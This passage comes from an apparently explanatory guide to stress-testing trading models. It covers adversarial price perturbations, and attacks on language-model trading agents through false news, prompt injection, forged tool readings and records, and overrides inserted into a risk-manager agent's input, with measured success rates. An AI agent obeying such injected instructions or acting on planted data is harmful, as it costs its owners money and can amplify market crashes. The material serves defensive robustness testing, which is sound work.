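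The random changes appear to have little effect because flips towards a rise and flips towards a fall cancel out. In a wider test on 15 stocks, Nehemya and colleagues reported an "untargeted fooling rate" of 15.6% to 18.1% for random changes and 39.6% to 43.9% for computed ones. They define this rate as the share of inputs misclassified, but the networks already misclassified about a third of unaltered inputs, so the random figures make sense only as the share of forecasts that changed. On that reading, random noise of 0.02% of the price flipped about one forecast in six, which should worry a model's owner even if no attacker exists.

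A change computed on one network worked almost as well on the other two, making them forecast a rise on 93% to 95% of inputs for IBM and Apple. However, all three networks shared their input code.

The test assumes that an attacker controls the data feed and that the firm doesn't compare it with another source. The result is therefore most relevant to a firm that relies on a single data feed. It provides little evidence of what someone could achieve by placing orders.

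### Reinforcement-learning traders

Some trading models choose actions directly instead of forecasting a price. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. A deep Q-network, a common type of reinforcement learning model, estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its decision margin is the gap between the two highest estimates.

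Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020) tested two such traders in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*. The simpler one used one-minute prices from the Russian stock market and could buy one share, sell it or wait. The other, built with the open-source software TensorTrade, used hourly data and chose among 181 actions, which combined trade sizes with rules for closing a position.

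The researchers altered only the newest entry in each input. For the simple trader, they used a single-step gradient attack and raised its size from 0.0001 to 0.001 when smaller changes failed. Since prices were measured relative to the minute's opening price, these changes were roughly 0.01% to 0.1% of that price. They also kept the altered prices possible, so that the high was never below the opening price, the low was never above it, and the close stayed between the high and the low.

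Attacking every step changed the simple trader's action in 21,001 of 31,779 attempts, or 66%. Only 6 of 242 attempts succeeded against the TensorTrade trader, but an attempt counted as a success only if it changed the type of action, for example from buying to selling. The researchers had also scaled the changes to this trader's inputs by hand. The low figure may therefore reflect the stricter definition of success or a weak search as much as the trader's robustness.

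A simpler test in the same study delays the newest entry by one step. It needs no gradient or knowledge of the model, and a slow connection could accidentally cause the same delay. This makes it a sensible first test for any trading model that depends on fresh data.

A changed action also affects later steps, because the trader then has different holdings. Counting flipped actions is therefore not enough, and the tester needs to measure the difference in money between paired runs. Reward is a poor substitute for that measurement. The TensorTrade trader's reward was based on the Sharpe ratio, and attacks meant to cause any wrong action lowered its total reward by millions of units. But its net worth differed by no more than a few hundred dollars, on a portfolio that began with $10,000 and ten bitcoins. Attacks meant to cause a particular action changed its net worth by up to about $2,000.

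A tester without access to a trading model can train an imitation of it by watching the model's actions. Zeng and colleagues describe experiments by Piazza and colleagues in which attacks computed on an imitation also harmed the original model, even when the imitation had learned from imperfect records. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives limited protection if outsiders can observe its trades.

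Attacking each step separately may also miss a sequence of changes that do more harm together. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) trains a trading agent against a second agent that learns to choose damaging economic conditions over time. This is meant to make the trader more robust, but a tester could use a similar agent to look for damaging sequences. These sequences would change the economy itself, so the right action might change too.

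### Financial tests since 2025

Ma's 2026 study of gold forecasts attacked images of prices. The strongest recent test on prices themselves is an undergraduate research project, *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025). It used daily prices of S&P 500 stocks from May 2015 to May 2025 and a neural network called N-HiTS, which reads 100 days and forecasts the next 20. Luszczynski trained the network on 360 stocks and attacked it on the first 300 days of each of 72 others.

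The study compares searches for price changes that would maximise the average forecast error with searches for changes that would raise or lower the forecast's slope, measured between its first and last points. Each daily price could change by up to 2% of the stock's median price.

| Aim of the search | Average error | Slope of the forecast, per day |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | $2.15 | 3.4 cents |
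| Largest error | $3.38 | 3.5 cents |
| Steeper rise | $2.26 | 6.8 cents |
| Fall | $2.23 | about 0 cents |

The search for a steeper rise doubled the slope but raised the error by only 5%. This change could lead a trading rule that buys when the forecast slopes upwards to make very different trades, yet a tester who checked only the average error would hardly notice it. The search for the largest error raised the error by 57% but left the slope almost unchanged. The search should therefore target whichever property of the forecast the trading rule uses.

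A 2% limit is generous, because it is larger than a typical daily move for many large stocks and it applied to every day. At 0.5%, the slope still rose by 30%. Luszczynski tested only one type of network, with full access to its gradient. Luszczynski also reports no random-noise baseline, so it is unclear how much random changes of the same size would have tilted the forecasts.

The study also doesn't convert the tilted forecasts into trades. According to Zeng and colleagues, an earlier experiment did. In 2022, Gallagher and colleagues attacked networks that forecast stock prices from 30-day windows, scaling the changes to typical daily volatility. In a simulated backtest, cumulative profit fell steadily as the changes grew, and losses reached about $200,000 when the changes were moderate.

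### Common mistakes

Weak searches are the most common reason for overstating robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists the usual causes: too few steps, unsuitable step sizes, and a loss that doesn't match the attack's aim. Faghan and colleagues also tried a more elaborate search on their simple trader, but limited it to 100 iterations to save computing time. It changed the action in 41% of attempts, against 66% for the single-step method. Running only the elaborate search would have made the trader look much more robust than it was.

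The remedy is to run several searches and count an input as robust only if the model's prediction stays correct under all of them. Suppose a model is right on inputs 1 to 60 out of 100. One search flips its predictions on inputs 1 to 30, and another flips them on inputs 21 to 50. Each search alone gives a robust accuracy of 30%, but only ten predictions stay correct under both, so the combined figure is 10%. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks for this purpose, and notes that many models that had seemed reliable did much worse against it.

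A model can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to an adversary, though some reports present a noise test as evidence of robustness. The linear Ford model lost 0.27 points under random orders and 18 points under orders chosen by gradient search, which used a small fraction of the capital. A validator who had stopped after the random orders would have recorded only the smaller loss.

The opposite mistake is to count failures on inputs that could never occur, such as overlapping price windows that give different values for the same minute. Nehemya and colleagues' fixed change has this problem if it alters each position in the window differently, because applying it again every minute would require past prices to keep changing. Their test didn't reveal this because they sampled each input separately.

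An attack that changes each value the same way in every input containing it is harder to compute, but it can still raise a model's error. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* adds up the gradients from all the inputs that contain a value and makes one change to that value. On data from electricity transformers, with changes of up to 10%, this raised the average squared error of four networks by 10.9%. Standard gradient attacks, adapted by picking one of their conflicting changes to each value at random, raised it by 4.6% to 6.4%. Luszczynski avoided conflicting changes by altering the price series once and recalculating moving averages and other derived inputs from it, as any test of a price model should.

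Testing at a single budget can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model C has a robust accuracy of 50% when prices can change by 0.01% and 5% when they can change by 0.02%, while model D has 45% and 40%. C does better in a test at 0.01%, but D is much safer if the data feed can be wrong by 0.02%. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget, with the random-noise baseline on the same chart, shows where each model starts to fail. The owner can then compare that point with the errors and manipulation the model is likely to face.

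## Testing trading agents built on language models

A trading agent built on a language model reads news and social media posts, looks up prices with software tools and keeps written records of its trades. A tester can perturb these inputs by inserting a false sentence, a wrong tool reading or a forged record. A sentence can't be changed by 0.02% the way a price can, so testers have to limit the size of perturbations and search for them differently than they do for price models.

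### From a news feed to an order

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with a common design. Each day, software turns recent prices, returns and volatility into text. A search selects the items that seem most relevant to the asset from that day's news and a store of older material. The language model reads this and its notes from earlier days, then answers "buy", "sell" or "hold". Its decision is added to the notes, so a false news item can influence trades long after it appeared.

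A false item has no direct effect unless the search retrieves it, so Liu and colleagues measured exposure, the share of retrieved items that were false. Exposure reached 69% in their main test. Few real agents would read mostly false news, so this test gave the attacker more influence than an attacker would usually have.

Larger systems divide the work among several language-model agents. Analysts each summarise one source, researchers argue for and against buying, a trader proposes an order, and a risk manager approves or changes it. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found that TradingAgents, a popular system of this kind, took more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration.

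Anyone can post a false claim where an agent's search might find it, or try prompt injection, which means putting instructions to the language model in text it will read. Altering a tool, the stored records or the agent's instructions usually requires access to the operator's systems or suppliers. A test that simulates an outsider's attack can limit the number of false items, their share of what the agent reads and how many days the attack lasts, and can require each item to look like ordinary news.

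### The paired run

A backtest becomes a robustness test when the tester runs it a second time with a false item inserted:

1. Fix the period, starting capital, model version and instructions. Run the agent over the recorded data and keep every input, decision and holding.
2. Run it again from the same starting point, with one false item inserted on one day.
3. Compare the two decisions on that day.
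4. Let both runs continue to the end, then compare their later decisions, returns and drawdowns.

The maximum drawdown is the largest fall in a portfolio's value from an earlier peak. If V is the value on day t and P is the highest value up to that day:

Maximum drawdown = max over t of (P − V) / P

Suppose the clean run rises from $10,000 to $11,000, dips to $10,450 and ends at $11,500. The altered run also rises to $11,000, but dips to $9,350 before ending at $11,500. Both runs return 15%, so comparing returns shows no effect. The drawdown is 5% in the clean run and 15% in the altered run, and an owner with a 10% drawdown limit would have closed that account.

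Step 3 measures the immediate effect, and step 4 adds the later effects of the agent's changed holdings and notes. Rizvani and colleagues followed this design closely by altering headlines on only one day per run. Most other studies insert false items every day, which measures the effect of a sustained campaign but makes it hard to tell which item caused the damage.

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only data from January to March 2026, after its language models were trained, to avoid testing them on data they had memorized.

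### Random variation and the number of repeats

A language model normally picks each word at random, favouring likelier ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Two clean runs can therefore differ, and a tester who makes only one clean run and one altered run may mistake this difference for an effect of the false item. The remedy is to repeat the clean run too and count how often the agent's decisions change.

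Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, asked their agent for the same decision ten times for each of 15 US stocks, at a low temperature and with no false item. None of the 150 decisions changed. If the trials were independent, the true rate of random changes would be below 2% with 95% confidence. But the ten trials for each stock used the same input, and counting only the 15 stocks as independent raises the limit to 18%.

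Na and colleagues found more variation, even though they set the temperature to zero. They ran parts of their experiment three times on the same 50 combinations of asset and day. The success rate of a given attack had a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points between runs. If a tester runs two attacks k times each and compares the averages, the standard error of the difference is:

Standard error = 4.5 × √(2 / k)

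With three repeats this is 3.7 points, so a gap of less than about 7 points could easily be chance. Detecting a gap of 5 points takes seven repeats. A test with more days or a less variable agent would need fewer repeats, so the tester should measure the variation before choosing k.

Repeating a test reduces only the randomness that comes from the model. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* averages five runs for each setting, but all of them cover Apple shares in November 2021. Even a hundred runs on the same data would not show whether the result holds for another company or in a falling market.

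### False news and false instructions

In their study of false news, Wang and Saxena gave the language model GPT-4o-mini a day's prices and indicators, its current position and a news text, and asked it for one order. The study covered roughly 10,000 decisions. The main comparison used 25 texts with false market information and 20 prompt injections, each tried ten times on every stock. An attack succeeded if it changed the action or the number of shares.

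False information changed 62% of decisions on average. Prompt injections changed 14%, or 16% excluding those that tried to misuse tools the agent didn't have. The difference makes sense because the agent is instructed to trade on news, so a false report of bad news fits its task, while a command to ignore its instructions conflicts with it. A developer who tested only for prompt injection would have missed most of the weakness.

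The average was 62%, but the rate was 34% for Microsoft and 87% for Amazon. A set of false technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it would otherwise have bought. A smaller set of attacks never changed the agent's decision when it already owned the stock. This is not evidence of robustness, because the agent had already decided to sell without an attack. Testers should therefore start the agent from several positions.

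Wording mattered as much as content. One false claim succeeded every time, but never after the researchers removed a single cue that made it look credible. A tester who tried only the second version would have wrongly concluded that the agent was robust, the same error as relying on a weak gradient search. Presentation can mislead testers in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision in 46% of trials when the false item appeared as an ordinary headline, but never when it appeared in a block labelled as adversarial.

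Newer models in the study gave only partial protection. The success rate of five strong attacks fell from 65% with GPT-4o-mini to 44% with GPT-4o and 45% with GPT-5. None of these models is recent, but later ones also sold in response to false news in Wang and Saxena's market simulation, described below.

Repeating the decision on clean input rules out chance, but some of the 62% could come from adding any text at all. Adding an item that favours no particular direction tests for this, as a random-noise baseline would. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, fake posts that were positive or negative at random raised the return by 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points. Consistently negative posts lowered it by up to 4.4 points, so the direction of the posts caused the loss.

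An agent that ignored all news would pass every one of these tests. The tester also needs genuine announcements that should change the agent's decision, and should count how often the agent fails to act on them or a filter in front of it blocks them. Wang and Saxena recommend comparing defences at the same rate of wrongly blocked news.

Liu and colleagues automated the search for harmful news items. Their system slightly changes the meaning of real news items and discards versions that differ too much from the original or that a detector flags as false. It then favours the kinds of change that altered earlier decisions. Over 60 days of Bitcoin trading in March and April 2023, the system changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.67%). Three general-purpose methods each changed between 9 and 13.

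The search changed three more decisions than the best of those methods, a difference that chance could explain. It also altered the agent's instructions to give it biases such as overconfidence, which someone who can only post news could not do. Without that step, the search changed 14 decisions, which is a better estimate of the risk from an outsider.

### False tool readings and false records

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, paired unaltered runs of trading agents with runs that changed one component. The changes introduced faulty tools, faulty records or false news. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large Nasdaq stocks during one October, with no trading costs. The adaptive agent decides which tools to use and when. The procedural agent always goes through the same stages of analysis, decision and order.

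| What changed | Agent | Return, clean | Return, altered | Drawdown, clean | Drawdown, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Adaptive | 11.59% | 5.26% | 4.67% | 4.92% |
| Agent's instructions | Adaptive | 7.81% | 0.89% | 2.33% | 8.12% |
| Agent's instructions | Procedural | 0.91% | 0.57% | 1.59% | 1.83% |
| Stored trade records | Adaptive | 7.81% | 1.88% | 2.33% | 3.41% |
| Stored trade records | Procedural | 0.99% | −0.17% | 1.53% | 1.74% |
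| Reading of current holdings | Adaptive | 7.81% | 9.83% | 2.33% | 3.12% |
| Reading of current holdings | Procedural | 0.91% | −61.02% | 1.59% | 91.97% |

The measured harm from false news depends on which clean run is used as the baseline. The adaptive agent gained 7.81% without a news feed, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with false news. False news therefore lowered its return by 6.33 percentage points compared with the genuine-news run, but by only 2.55 points compared with the run without news.

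The procedural agent gained 5.83% with false news, but only 0.91% and 0.99% in its two clean runs. Yan and colleagues describe the false-news result as close to the clean one and a sign of partial robustness, but the comparison lacks a clean run with genuine news. The two clean runs also had quite different volatilities, 9.29% and 5.70%. If their settings were the same, chance alone has a large effect, and the 0.34-point loss with altered instructions may also be due to chance.

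Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 61% loss. The researchers altered the function that reports the agent's holdings, so that it always showed the procedural agent owning a stock. The agent kept selling shares it didn't have and built a huge short position in a rising market. For the adaptive agent, the function always reported no holding in one stock, so the agent kept buying it. The stock rose and the agent made more money than in the clean run, although its largest position grew from 39% of the portfolio to 63%.

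False prices also caused errors that continued after the false reports ended. When a tool falsely reported that Microsoft and Apple had fallen about 60%, the adaptive agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the tool reported a rebound, and the agent sold everything. On the third day it did nothing, because its reasoning still included nine Apple shares it had already sold.

A trading agent can receive wrong data without an attacker. A broker's system might return yesterday's holdings after a failed update, or a data supplier might misplace a decimal point. Freezing the reported holdings for one day and sending one wrong price are therefore good first tests for any trading agent, and neither requires writing false news.

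### Changed decisions and lost money

The share of decisions that an attack changes is a poor predictor of losses. In the Bitcoin test of Liu and colleagues, the agent gained 23.50% without an attack. Under the three general-purpose attacks, which changed 15% to 22% of its decisions, it gained between 39.86% and 52.73%. Under the strongest attack, it gained 22.27%. Someone looking only at returns would have concluded that three of the four attacks improved the agent.

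Na and colleagues measured the link more directly by changing a single day's decision and calculating the effect on a $100,000 portfolio. Overriding the risk manager's rules changed 97.2% of the decisions that could change, but the median effect was zero and the average was a loss of $43. The portfolio could not sell short, so changing "hold" to "sell" had no effect when it held no shares. Reversing the trader's objective changed only 15.9% of decisions. It gained $40 on average because of a few large gains, but the median successful attack of this kind lost $85.

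Whether a forced trade makes or loses money depends on which way the market moves. Wang and Saxena's study of false news includes a two-month backtest on six stocks, in which the agent started with $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A campaign that pushed the agent to buy every day raised the portfolio's final value by an average of $1,309, mostly because of one stock, but also raised its maximum drawdown by 7.9 points. A campaign that pushed it to sell lowered the final value by $309 and the maximum drawdown by 4.1 points. A single false item on one day changed the final value by an average of $30 to $125, which is small compared with ordinary market noise.

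A report should therefore give the changed decisions, the return and the drawdown together. Starting the paired run on many dates also helps, because a forced purchase that made money in March may lose money in May.

### Are several agents safer than one?

A second agent might catch a false claim or repeat it as fact. Three studies compared teams of agents with a single agent that used the same language model. Lower figures in the table mean less damage.

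| Study | Measure | One agent | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Decisions changed by false information | 75% | 9%, 28% and 74% |
| Na and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Other decisions changed to "buy" | 70.2% | 29.1% to 48.1% |
| Na and colleagues, Qwen3 | Other decisions changed to "buy" | 87.9% | 60.1% to 82.2% |
| *Contagion on the Trading Floor* | Return lost when 75% of posts were negative fakes | 5.4 points | 0.8 to 4.4 points |

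The studies found that a team can be harder to mislead than a single agent, but they differ on which kind of team. In Wang and Saxena's safest design, three analysts report to an aggregator, which writes a summary for the trader. This design cut the attack success rate to 9%, and a chain of news analyst, risk evaluator and trader cut it to 28%. When the analysts debated for two rounds and the trader read the whole discussion, the rate was 74%, about the same as for a single agent.

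The false claim reached at least one intermediate agent's output in every run. In the two safer designs, the trader received a cautious summary and usually did not act on it. The debate turned the claim into an apparent consensus. These rates are rough because they come from eight stocks and one text for each of five types of attack.

Na and colleagues tested a similar central design, in which one agent reads three analysts' reports and then decides. With GPT-4.1, this design was often the easiest to mislead. When they rewrote one analyst's objective, the final decision changed to "sell" on 55.7% of the days when it could have changed. When the analysts decided by majority vote instead, the figure was 0.3%.

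Much of this conflict comes from differences in the type of attack. Rewriting an analyst's objective requires access to the system, while Wang and Saxena's attacker could only post text. When Na and colleagues altered only the news, the central design's decision changed to "sell" on 5.6% of days and to "buy" on 23.6%, much closer to the 9% for the aggregator.

Misleading a single analyst can change the result of a majority vote. With GPT-4.1, altered news changed the vote to "buy" on 44.2% of the available days. On 44.6% of those days, at least one honest analyst was already voting to buy, so one misled analyst was enough to complete a majority. Corrupting the inputs of two analysts raised the success rate to 68.7%.

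In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, a plain team of agents lost 4.4 points of return under attack, while a team designed to compare evidence from pairs of sources lost 0.8. The attacker was a fixed script that posted negative messages, and one that adapted to the team's design might cause larger losses.

A team of agents also gives an attacker with inside access more agents to target. Na and colleagues added an override to the input of the risk manager, the agent that makes the final decision, and got the decision they wanted on 95.5% to 98.9% of the available days. The earlier agents, which were not attacked, made almost no difference. A tester should mislead each agent in turn, including the last one, and run a single agent built on the same model as a baseline.

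### Many similar agents in one market

If thousands of investors use similar agents, a single headline could make them all sell at once, and their sales would lower the price that every agent reads next. A paired run of one agent on recorded prices cannot detect this crowding.

There is evidence that language models make similar decisions. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten forecasters built on language models were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. Under the standard formula for n equally correlated forecasts, this implies a correlation ρ of about 0.68:

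Number of independent forecasts = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Wang and Saxena first rated 15 published designs for trading agents, using a set of criteria they call FARSIGHT. No paper describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none both records where a news item came from and checks it against a second source. Seven designs have public code, but none of it enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. The code also cannot send orders to a broker, so anyone who deploys it has to add that part and could add limits too.

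In a further test, three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each managed 300 shares in 108 situations and answered three times per situation. The situations combined nine recent price changes, two positions, three stocks and the presence or absence of one false headline about a regulatory investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold after the headline, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after large falls if it was already losing money, and Gemini more often bought.

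Old hoaxes had similar effects on the models. In 2000, a fake press release cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. When the researchers gave the models this story with another company's name, all three sold everything every time.

Another test used the false Associated Press tweet of 2013. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama and in 96% when it referred only to "the President". In most cases where Gemini did not sell, its answer mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. A model can therefore look robust to a famous hoax because the hoax was in its training data, so testers should use new false items.

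To study crowding, Wang and Saxena simulated one hour of trading in a single $100 stock. Each agent held 300 shares, decided every 240 seconds and traded with the frequencies measured for one of the models. They ran each setting 50 times and reused the same random price movements across settings, so these runs were also paired. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the false headline made the price fall by at least 5% in 92% of runs. With 300 or more agents of any of the three models, it caused a fall of at least 5% in every run.

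In another test, a large outside seller caused a crash of 9.2%, similar to the US "flash crash" of 2010. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened it to 17.3%, because they sold as the price fell. Gemini agents deepened it to 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect.

The researchers then added two controls that work without the language model. One freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. The other limits each position and stops an agent from trading after a 3% loss. Either control brought the crash back to 9.2%, though halts also cause some false alarms. Together they reduced the fall after the false headline from 9.6% to 1.1%. A limit that sold the shares automatically made falls worse, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits, and 400 of 450 shocks led to a fall of more than half.

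### From simulated markets to real ones

One assumption largely determines the size of these crashes. For every dollar that the price falls below $100, other traders buy 80 shares per second. If someone sells at a constant rate, the price settles where purchases match sales:

Fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

The outside seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 per second. The formula gives a fall of $9.17, and the simulation gave 9.2%. The same sale caused a fall of 4.6% when Wang and Saxena doubled the other traders' demand and 18.4% when they halved it. The figures of 9.2% and 17.3% therefore depend on the chosen market depth and do not forecast what would happen to a particular stock.

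That market is thin. The 400 agents own 120,000 shares, worth $12 million. For a stock that trades $1 billion a day and has a daily volatility of 1.5%, the square-root law given earlier implies that selling $12 million would move the price by about 0.08%, compared with 9.6% in the simulation. The law applies to orders spread over time, so a four-minute rush to sell would have a larger effect, but it would still take far more agents to crash a heavily traded stock. In Wang and Saxena's tests, the number needed rose roughly in proportion to the market's depth.

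Crashes also depended on the agents' timing. When each agent had its own interval between decisions, from 60 to 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in 13% of runs instead of all of them, and 600 agents did so in 97%.

The comparisons between settings are more reliable than the sizes of the falls. DeepSeek agents deepened the outside crash by at least 3.5 points in all 15 variations of the market, and the two controls always removed nearly all of the effect. This is good evidence that selling on falling prices can amplify a crash and that a halt outside the model can prevent the amplification. Agents now in use may behave like DeepSeek or like Luna, and each owner can find out which by testing the agent on falling prices.

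Such agents already trade with real money. According to Wang and Saxena, the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for agent trading by September 2026, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com also let customers connect agents. In a market five times as deep as the simulated one, 1,500 agents, equal to about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, were enough to cause a crash. But they would all have to hold the same stock and follow the same model. The number of accounts doesn't show how much money the agents control or which models they use.

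Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 13 questions, covering correlated decisions and herding among trading agents. The warning and the questions did not create any new rules.

An SEC rule requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The rule also covers orders from agents, so agents face some limits even if their designs include none. However, an agent that sells 300 shares it already owns needs no credit, and a check that looks at each order separately would probably let the sale through even if hundreds of other agents were selling at the same time.

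## Whether the more accurate model is also the more robust

A developer who has trained several models usually keeps the one with the best historical score. This habit is dangerous if more accurate models tend to be more fragile, and the tests described so far don't settle whether they do. On Ford's order book, the linear model was less accurate than the plain neural network but lost less under attack. On gold data, two networks with almost equal scores reacted very differently to attack. Each of these comparisons covers only a few models, but a much larger one appeared in June 2026.

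### Twenty-one forecasters and four kinds of fault

In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 21 forecasting models, ranging from a rule that repeats the last value to large models pretrained on many kinds of data. They used four datasets from electricity transformers, one of electricity consumption and one of weather. Each model read 336 past values and forecast the next 96, once from the original history and once with a fault inserted. The researchers tested four kinds of fault at five severities, with 20 pairs of histories for each combination of dataset, fault and severity. They placed each fault where it was likely to affect the forecast most, for example near a change of trend.

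| Fault | Change to the history | Median rise in error | Runs with at least ten times the error | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock with distorted timing | A spike or brief shift, displaced in time | 3.7% | 0% | 0.925 |
| Broken dependency | Related series react to one event with the wrong delay, size or direction | 0.1% | 0% | 0.952 |
| Regime change with missing data | New trend, cycle and volatility, with gaps around the switch | about 18,000% | 86% | 0.032 |
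| Cascading failure | A faulty sensor distorts related series, which then lose readings | about 1,400% | 56% | 0.055 |

The last column is Spearman's rank correlation between the models' ranking by error on the original histories and their ranking by error on the faulty ones. It is 1 when the two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The first two faults barely changed any model's error, so they could hardly change the ranking. Under the other two, a model's rank on the original histories barely predicted its rank on the faulty ones.

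Zhao and colleagues also report an overall correlation of −0.544 between accuracy and robustness. If the two were unrelated, a correlation this strong would arise only about 1% of the time. They conclude that choosing a forecaster by its clean error systematically favours fragile models. This conclusion, which would be a serious concern for anyone who selects models by backtest, depends on how the study measures robustness.

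### Dividing by the clean error

The overall correlation ranks models by their relative degradation:

Relative degradation = (error on faulty histories / error on original histories − 1) × 100%

Relative degradation has a model's clean error as its denominator, so the same added error produces a larger figure for a more accurate model. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked six large forecasting models, warn that a relative measure of this kind can overstate the damage to a model whose clean error is very low. The table shows the effect for eight of the 21 models. Its last two columns rank them among all 21, first by relative degradation and then by the average error the faults added.

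| Model | Clean error | Error with faults | Accuracy rank | Robustness rank, relative | Robustness rank, added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 3 | 21 | 11 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| TCN | 0.874 | 7.4 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| FEDformer | 1.072 | 24.3 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
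| Repeat the last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 21 | 4 | 18 |

iTransformer had a lower error than the repeat-the-last-value rule both with and without faults. Yet it came last in relative robustness, while the rule came fourth.

When all 21 models are ranked by added error, the correlation between accuracy and robustness is 0.04 instead of −0.544. This change comes mainly from dropping the division by clean error, not from switching from medians to averages, because ranking the models by their average ratio of faulty to clean error still gives −0.48. The 0.04 correlation suggests that accurate forecasters are neither more nor less likely to be robust, but with only 21 models, it is also compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction.

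One of the study's warnings still holds after the change of measure. The three pretrained models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had the largest added errors, and TimesFM was the second most accurate model on clean data. N-BEATS is a counterexample, since it was the most accurate model and had the fourth-smallest added error.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to finance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test financial data, and two of their six datasets are 15-minute versions of two others. The faults are also designed scenarios, so the results do not show how the models would respond to small changes chosen to do harm.

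### Robust or merely unresponsive

The LSTM and the GRU, two networks with a memory, hardly reacted to the faults. This may be less impressive than it looks, because every test scored the forecast against the original future, even when the altered history appeared to show a new regime. The faults would not have reduced the accuracy of a model that ignored its input. In a real market, a new trend might continue, and a model that followed it would be right, but this benchmark would count its forecast as an error.

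The two networks did use their inputs, since their clean errors of 0.73 and 0.68 were well below the 1.24 from repeating the last value. N-BEATS was much more accurate, with a clean error of 0.45. The two networks were probably stable because both designs normally compute the forecast from values limited to between −1 and 1, which limits how much an extreme input can change it.

Many of the faults were extreme. The simplest rule copies the last value, so its average squared error of 129.5 implies that faults typically moved that value by about 11, ten times the rule's usual error. A network that limits the effect of extreme values can resist such faults but still be vulnerable to small adversarial changes, because these stay in the range where it responds normally.

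To identify an unresponsive price model, a tester can replace each day's input with another day's, chosen at random, and check whether the forecast changes. If the model forecasts rises and falls about equally often, and its forecasts depend on its inputs, roughly half the forecasts should change. If almost none do, the model is barely responding to its inputs, and its robustness is not useful.

### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

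*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. According to one curve fitted to the results, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% roughly halves how much an image must be changed to fool the classifier.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for some data. In their example, each case belongs to one of two equally likely classes. One strong input indicates the correct class 95% of the time, and an attacker cannot reverse it. Many weak inputs each lean slightly towards the correct class, and their average is right more than 99% of the time. The attacker can make all the weak inputs lean the other way by changing each one slightly.

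Suppose a model is wrong on only 1% of unaltered cases. In 5% of cases, the strong input points to the wrong class. The model can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so it must side with the weak inputs in the other four-fifths. An attack makes the remaining 95% of cases look the same, with the strong input pointing one way and the weak inputs the other. The model again sides with the weak inputs at least four times out of five, but now they are wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 95% × 1/5 = 19%. If the strong input is right with probability p, the general limit is:

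Robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × (1 − historical accuracy)

A model that used only the strong input would score 95% with or without the attack. More data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because it comes from the data's structure.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images have a different structure. They call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. For two classes, "rise" and "fall", their proof uses this score:

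s(x) = (distance from x to the nearest fall − distance from x to the nearest rise) / 2r

The model forecasts a rise if the score is positive. At a genuine rise, the distance to the nearest rise is zero and the distance to the nearest fall is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. Changing the input by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so the score moves by less than 1 and stays positive. The same argument works for falls, so the model is perfectly accurate and no change smaller than r can make its forecast wrong.

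Four image datasets met this condition at the usual perturbation budgets, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy pictures. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, images from different classes were at least 0.212 apart, and the usual budget is 0.031. The example of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet the condition because random noise makes its two classes overlap.

The proof shows that a suitable model exists, but ordinary training may not find it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, standard training gave 93.81% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The most robust network scored 84.69% on unaltered images and 52.32% under attack. Choosing the robust network therefore still lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about nine points, which the researchers attribute to current training methods.

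### Which assumption fits market data?

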